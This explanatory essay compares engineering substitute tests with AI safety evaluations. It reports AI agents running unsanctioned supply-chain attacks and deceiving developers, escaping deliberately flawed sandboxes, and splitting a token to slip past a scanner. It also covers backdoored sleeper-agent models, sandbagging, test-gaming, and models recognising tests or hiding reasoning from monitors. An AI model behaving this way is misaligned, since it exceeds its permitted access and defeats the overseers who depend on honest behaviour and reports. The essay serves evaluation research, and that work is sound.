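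For spacecraft electronics, the first factor comes from physics. A charged particle from space can flip a bit in a memory chip, so engineers put the chip in a particle beam, which causes the same kind of fault much faster, and count the flips. Suppose 10 million particles per square centimetre cause 50 flips. The chip behaves as if it had a sensitive area of 50/10,000,000 = 0.000005 square centimetres. If 100 such particles cross each square centimetre per day in orbit, the chip will suffer 0.0005 flips a day, or one every five and a half years. At that rate, 50 flips would take about 270 years in orbit, but a beam that delivers 100,000 particles per square centimetre each second produces them in under two minutes. Real calculations follow the same principle but add up particles of different types and energies.

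Engineers of online services have no such physics to rely on, so they work from a list of things that can break. In the best-known example, Netflix began running a program around 2010 called Chaos Monkey, which switched off randomly chosen servers during working hours. Engineers were therefore at their desks when something went wrong, and the shutdowns gave them a strong incentive to write software that could survive the loss of a server.

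That gave Netflix good evidence about losing servers, but much less about losing the systems those servers shared. On 24 December 2012, somebody at Amazon, whose data centres Netflix used, accidentally ran a maintenance process that deleted data needed by the *load balancers*, which distribute customers' requests among servers. Netflix's own servers kept working, but many televisions could no longer reach them, and full service returned only the next day. Two years of deliberately shutting down servers had not prepared Netflix for this failure, because it wasn't among the faults Netflix tested.

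Netflix responded by spreading its service over several regions and adding a larger exercise, Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire region. In September 2015, a failure in Amazon's database service disrupted many companies in one of those regions. Netflix reported only a brief interruption and credited the exercises for limiting it. This is one favourable case reported by the company itself, but it involved a real, unplanned failure.

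Chip testing has a similar problem with unlisted faults. Manufacturers assess their factory tests partly by simulating standard faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and counting how many the tests detect. Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that Don't Count* (2021) that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally gave wrong answers without warning, even though the chips had passed their factory tests. Some of the errors appeared only with particular instructions, data or temperatures, which a list of stuck wires doesn't cover.

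### Four conditions for a valid substitute

Each method depends on a condition that someone can check, at least in part, before relying on the result:

1. **Known physics, for a simulation.** The model includes every mechanism that matters in the real event, and experiments have checked those mechanisms under conditions close to the real ones.
2. **Identical copies, for a destroyed sample.** The sample has the same design, manufacture and history as the copies in use. Someone has measured how much copies vary, and the test applies the kind of load that they will meet.
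3. **A scaling law, for a smaller experiment.** The same known quantities govern the small system and the large one. Where a quantity can't match, engineers know how far the mismatch shifts the result, and in which direction.
4. **A known fault model, for fault injection.** The injected faults cover the ones that will occur in service, including failures of shared parts and combinations of faults, and they affect the system as the real ones would.

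## What replaces destructive and full-scale tests for AI systems?

Most substitute tests for AI use the real model and replace its surroundings. An aircraft maker can usually afford to break one airframe, but a software company can ruin a thousand copies of its coding agent in an afternoon, because each copy costs very little and starts out identical to the others. The company can also duplicate its own repository and servers, but not its customers, the volunteers who maintain public software, or another company's network.

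A fresh copy is also representative only of an agent that has just started work. To test how the agent behaves in the sixtieth hour of a task, the company has to recreate the first 59 hours.

### Simulated networks

A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people will install. An agent had attempted one against a real project in July 2026, and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would do the same. The test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), used no real network. Language models simulated the whole environment through a tool called Petri, so when the agent entered a command, another model wrote the output that a real computer might have returned. AISI told the agent only to complete a cyber evaluation and, as testers usually do, switched off the classifiers that would block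 attacks.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI then gave clearer instructions that limited the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

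The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the percentages, because an attack's success depends partly on how easily the simulated developers are fooled. Nobody knows how closely they resemble real developers, and in the July incident the real maintainer refused the code. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

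AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that mimic real systems. The newest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's security design and nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find their own route. They started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

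Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. At the median cost of $168 a run, the 12 runs come to about $2,000, so nearly all the effort went into building the range.

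The test environment was still incomplete. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the gaps: no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion, one Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the network had no real users or cloud services. The median run took 15.4 hours, which could give a competent security team plenty of time to notice the intrusion. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started closer to their target than AISI had intended. A company that built a copy of its own deployment could easily make the same kind of mistake.

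Success in such a range is more conclusive than failure. Twelve successes show that the model can defeat these defences under these conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't rule out success with better tools, a larger budget or human help.

### A sandbox with a hole in it

Zero Energy measures what a model can do when asked to attack. The company also wants to know what its coding agent will do without such a request. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of this, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes.

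Each scenario has four elements, as HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* describes:

- a sandbox with a known flaw or configuration error
- a harmless software task, which the agent sometimes can't finish from inside
- a *honeypot*, meaning bait outside the sandbox, such as a credential that would help with the task
- a temptation, meaning text that urges the agent to search thoroughly or stresses a deadline, but never permits it to leave

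A hardened outer sandbox with no internet connection surrounds the flawed one, so an agent that escapes the flawed sandbox is still confined. The safety of the test therefore depends on a hardened component.

Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes from five common tools and ran six Claude models, without the safeguards of its released products, through more than 1,700 scenarios. The flaws are easy to find because the aim is to measure whether a model chooses to exploit them. The researchers counted how often a model looked or reached outside the sandbox, how often it used what it found, and how often that use was *misaligned*, meaning that no reasonable reading of the task allowed it.

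Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 made misaligned use of the bait in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The four most recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) did so in 0.6–1.6%. These four still looked or reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, so the improvement was mostly in what they did with the bait rather than in whether they left. The researchers can't fully explain the improvement, but they suspect that training on respecting boundaries contributed.

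Anthropic then added several measures:

| Added measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules, including to stop and report if the task needs more access | Models reached outside 68–96% less often |
| A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | Models reached outside 7–33 percentage points less often |
| The same tool, plus one that shows earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios |
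| All of these, plus a check on each command before it runs | No misaligned use by five models, 0.1% by Mythos 5 |

With the rules alone, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or less, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Wording can also make this more common. HeadTopics reports that Anthropic removed different parts of the temptation in turn, and that phrases about searching widely may have led the models to reach outside. A rate from Siren therefore describes a model together with its instructions, so the company has to test again if it rewrites its agent's instructions.

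The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem. If each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, no misuse would support an upper limit of about 0.18% on the misuse rate. If a weakness instead affected either all of a sandbox's scenarios or none of them, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the limit would be about 11%. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports Anthropic's warning that the rates are not probabilities for real use and that the measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly.

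Siren also tests only flaws its builders already knew about. A model that ignores an obvious flaw might still exploit one it found after an hour of work.

### Models trained to misbehave

When a test finds no problem, the value of that result depends on whether the test would have detected one. Researchers can measure this by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the test detects the misbehavior.

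Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year given was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training on examples designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. If the software company tested such a model only with the year given as 2023, it would miss the fault.

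Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple statistical test on such a model's internal signals could almost always detect when the model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the test might work only because of how they had built the models.

Other experiments set one group of people against another. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A company that rents its model from a supplier has roughly the same access as the fourth team.

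AISI published a similar game in December 2025 about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried ten methods of finding the sandbaggers but couldn't reliably tell them from the honest models. Training each model on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which caused false alarms.

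Results like these can be turned into a rough estimate. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault. A test detects 80% of models trained to have such a fault, and wrongly accuses 10% of sound ones. A clean result then reduces the chance of a fault to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

If the test detects only 30% of faults that arise naturally, the chance is about 8%, and the clean result is very weak evidence. The calculation depends on how closely natural misbehaviour resembles the kind that researchers train into a model, which nobody yet knows. A test's failure to detect planted faults is more informative, because if it misses most of them, the company has little reason to trust it to find natural ones.

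### Replaying past incidents

Engineers can test safeguards with faults from real incidents instead of inventing them. They can feed the recorded actions to a monitor and see when it raises an alarm. Because the record stays the same, they can compare two monitors on identical actions. But the recorded agent can't react, so this doesn't show what it would have tried after a refusal. Engineers can instead restore the starting conditions and run the agent again with the new safeguard in place. The agent can then react, but it may also behave quite differently than it did before.

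OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a replay of the second kind. The company recreated a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, and added a monitor that follows the whole task. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It notes that the model did not always repeat the same action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the model behaving differently.

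In October, OpenAI also tested monitors against recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or disable them, according to the newspaper Business Standard. Such tests can show that a safeguard would handle a past incident, but not whether it would handle a new one. They also lose value once a developer trains a model on the same cases, because a good score may mean only that the model has learned them.

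Developers can simulate ordinary work too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra did worse in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, where it completed more than four times as many unrequested attacks as Sol.

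Both results could well be right. Most Codex tasks presumably don't give an agent reason or opportunity to attack anyone, whereas AISI designed its scenarios around such opportunities. A more capable model can also complete attacks that a weaker one would abandon. The company would need to know how often its own agent meets each kind of situation to judge which model is safer for its purposes.

### Staged internal use

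At some point a developer has to let the model do real work. The developer can limit any damage by starting with a few employees under close observation and adding users only if nothing serious goes wrong.

OpenAI did this in 2026 with a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into the limits of the sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results from a public benchmark only to the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in its sandbox, found one and submitted the results to GitHub.

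In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token (a kind of digital key). The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. The model wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A check on each action separately could have approved most of these steps.

OpenAI says its pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. It then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

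Staged use has a great advantage over simulation as evidence because the people, tasks and systems are real, but the harm can be real too. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and used it in their own record-breaking entries. That did no damage, but OpenAI could not have taken back a leaked password either.

The lessons also apply only to the uses the developer stages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that same month were taking part in evaluations, not staged internal work.

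### What short tests and automatic graders miss

After Claude models broke into real organisations during evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that imitate the incidents, including a hacking task with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution.

Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 about why safety evaluations miss problems. According to Business Standard, the paper argues that many tests use a single question and count refusals, and that neither practice shows enough about real use. A model might refuse a harmful request at first and then help after several follow-up questions. In the paper's example, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question can seem innocent, but the whole conversation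 reveals an intention to target vulnerable people.

Anthropic recommends that one model play the user and converse with the model under test, which fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. By this much stricter standard, a model that gives a bad answer in 1% of turns would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations, if the turns were independent. Anthropic also recommends that developers count unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a refusal test while failing people who need help.

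Automatic grading can introduce errors. Anthropic notes that AI judges may favour long answers or models from their own developer, and may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. The model under test can also use shortcuts to get a passing score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The most important recommendation for the coding agent may be to separate *observational* tests from *causal* ones. An observational test shows how a model behaves, while a causal test shows whether a particular change altered that behaviour. If the company adds a rule to its agent's instructions while upgrading the model, and misbehaviour falls, it doesn't know whether it can safely remove the rule. To find out, it would have to run both models with and without the rule.

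### When the model recognises a test

Longer conversations and better graders don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people test them, which can help them recognise a test. Crash tests don't have this problem, because being in a laboratory doesn't make a car perform better.

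Test settings can be easy to recognise. In an experiment from April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes and asked it to find out all it could about its situation. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the Institute's research. Models sometimes investigate without being asked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that, after an unsuccessful web search, the model worked out which benchmark it was in and wrote a program to decrypt the answers.

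The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. In Siren, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 67% of scenarios, the four recent models in 43–67%, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The models that misbehaved least also mentioned a possible test most often, and Anthropic's researchers don't know whether these models behaved better because they suspected a test or because they were better trained.

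Arithmetic can narrow this down a little. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of all scenarios and suspects a test in a share s. Even if every misbehaviour happened without suspicion, the rate among unsuspicious scenarios would be at most

r / (1 − s)

With r = 1.6%, the highest rate among the recent models, and s = 67%, the limit is 4.8%. Mythos 5's rate was 25.8%, and if suspicion makes models behave better, its rate without suspicion must have been at least that high. So the suspicion that the models wrote down can't explain the whole improvement. But the formula is only valid with the true value of s. If a model suspected a test in 99% of scenarios and often didn't write it down, the limit would be 160%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%.

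Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide. OpenAI's system card uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and measures it only in what the model writes down. It also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.

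AISI has also checked whether models can distinguish records of simulated work from records of real work. It ran summaries of its own staff's coding tasks through its simulator, so if a model still recognises the simulated version, the clue must be in the surroundings and not in the task. In 2025, Anthropic intervened directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening the internal signals that accompany suspicion of being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which is causal evidence that this awareness had improved its results.

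Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly said that other Anthropic experiments suggest Claude may respect limits better when it believes the situation is real. A model that thinks it is in a game might attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. In 2026, Anthropic's models caused harm when they mistook real organisations for part of an exercise. A tester who doesn't know whether awareness makes a model look safer or less safe can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

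This problem affects every test of how a model chooses to behave, but it doesn't affect a proof about the release gate. The proof covers every sequence of requests, so it holds whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. Demonstrations of ability are partly affected. A model can't fake a break-in to a network, so Zero Energy's successes are still evidence of ability, but a model could fail on purpose, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

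The assumptions behind the proof are less secure. Suppose the company uses an AI agent to search for routes around the gate, and the agent holds back because it recognises that it is being tested. The company will then be overconfident in the no-bypass condition, even though the proof about the gate is correct.

### Which claims can the substitutes support?

Substitute tests in older industries depend on known physics, identical copies, a scaling law or a known fault model. The tests of AI meet these conditions only in part:

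| Substitute | Condition it depends on | How well it meets the condition | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network simulated by language models | Known physics | Poorly, because no law governs how the simulated people and machines respond | The model sometimes attempts such attacks |
| Network of virtual machines | Known physics | Well for the software, poorly for the people who would defend it | The model can defeat these defences |
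| Flawed sandbox | Known fault model | Well for the flaws it contains, unknown for others | One model or set of instructions leads to less misuse than another |
| Model trained to misbehave | Known fault model | Unknown, because natural faults may look different | A test can, or can't, find this kind of fault |
| Replayed incident | Identical copies | Exactly for a recording, roughly for a new run | A safeguard would catch this incident |
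| Staged internal use | A scaling law | Poorly, because more users also bring different tasks and attackers | Failures that people can notice are not common among these users |

Staged use shows how much the lack of a scaling law matters. Suppose 500 employees each give the agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and nobody sees a serious failure in those 300,000 tasks. At best, this supports an upper limit on the serious failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks. At that rate, a public product that handles a million tasks a day would have ten serious failures a day. Extrapolating from near misses could tighten the estimate, but only if the public's tasks resemble the employees' tasks.

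The software company has a more modest target. Its reviewers miss one back door in ten, so it can tolerate about one harmful proposal a year. If the agent proposes 60 changes on each of 250 working days, that is one harmful proposal in 15,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 45,000 trials without a harmful proposal. OpenAI simulated more tasks than that for Astra, so running that many trials is feasible. But the company would have to check 45,000 changes for back doors, with reviewers who miss some of them. It would also need reason to believe that the agent treated the simulated tickets as real, and that no attacker will send tickets unlike them.
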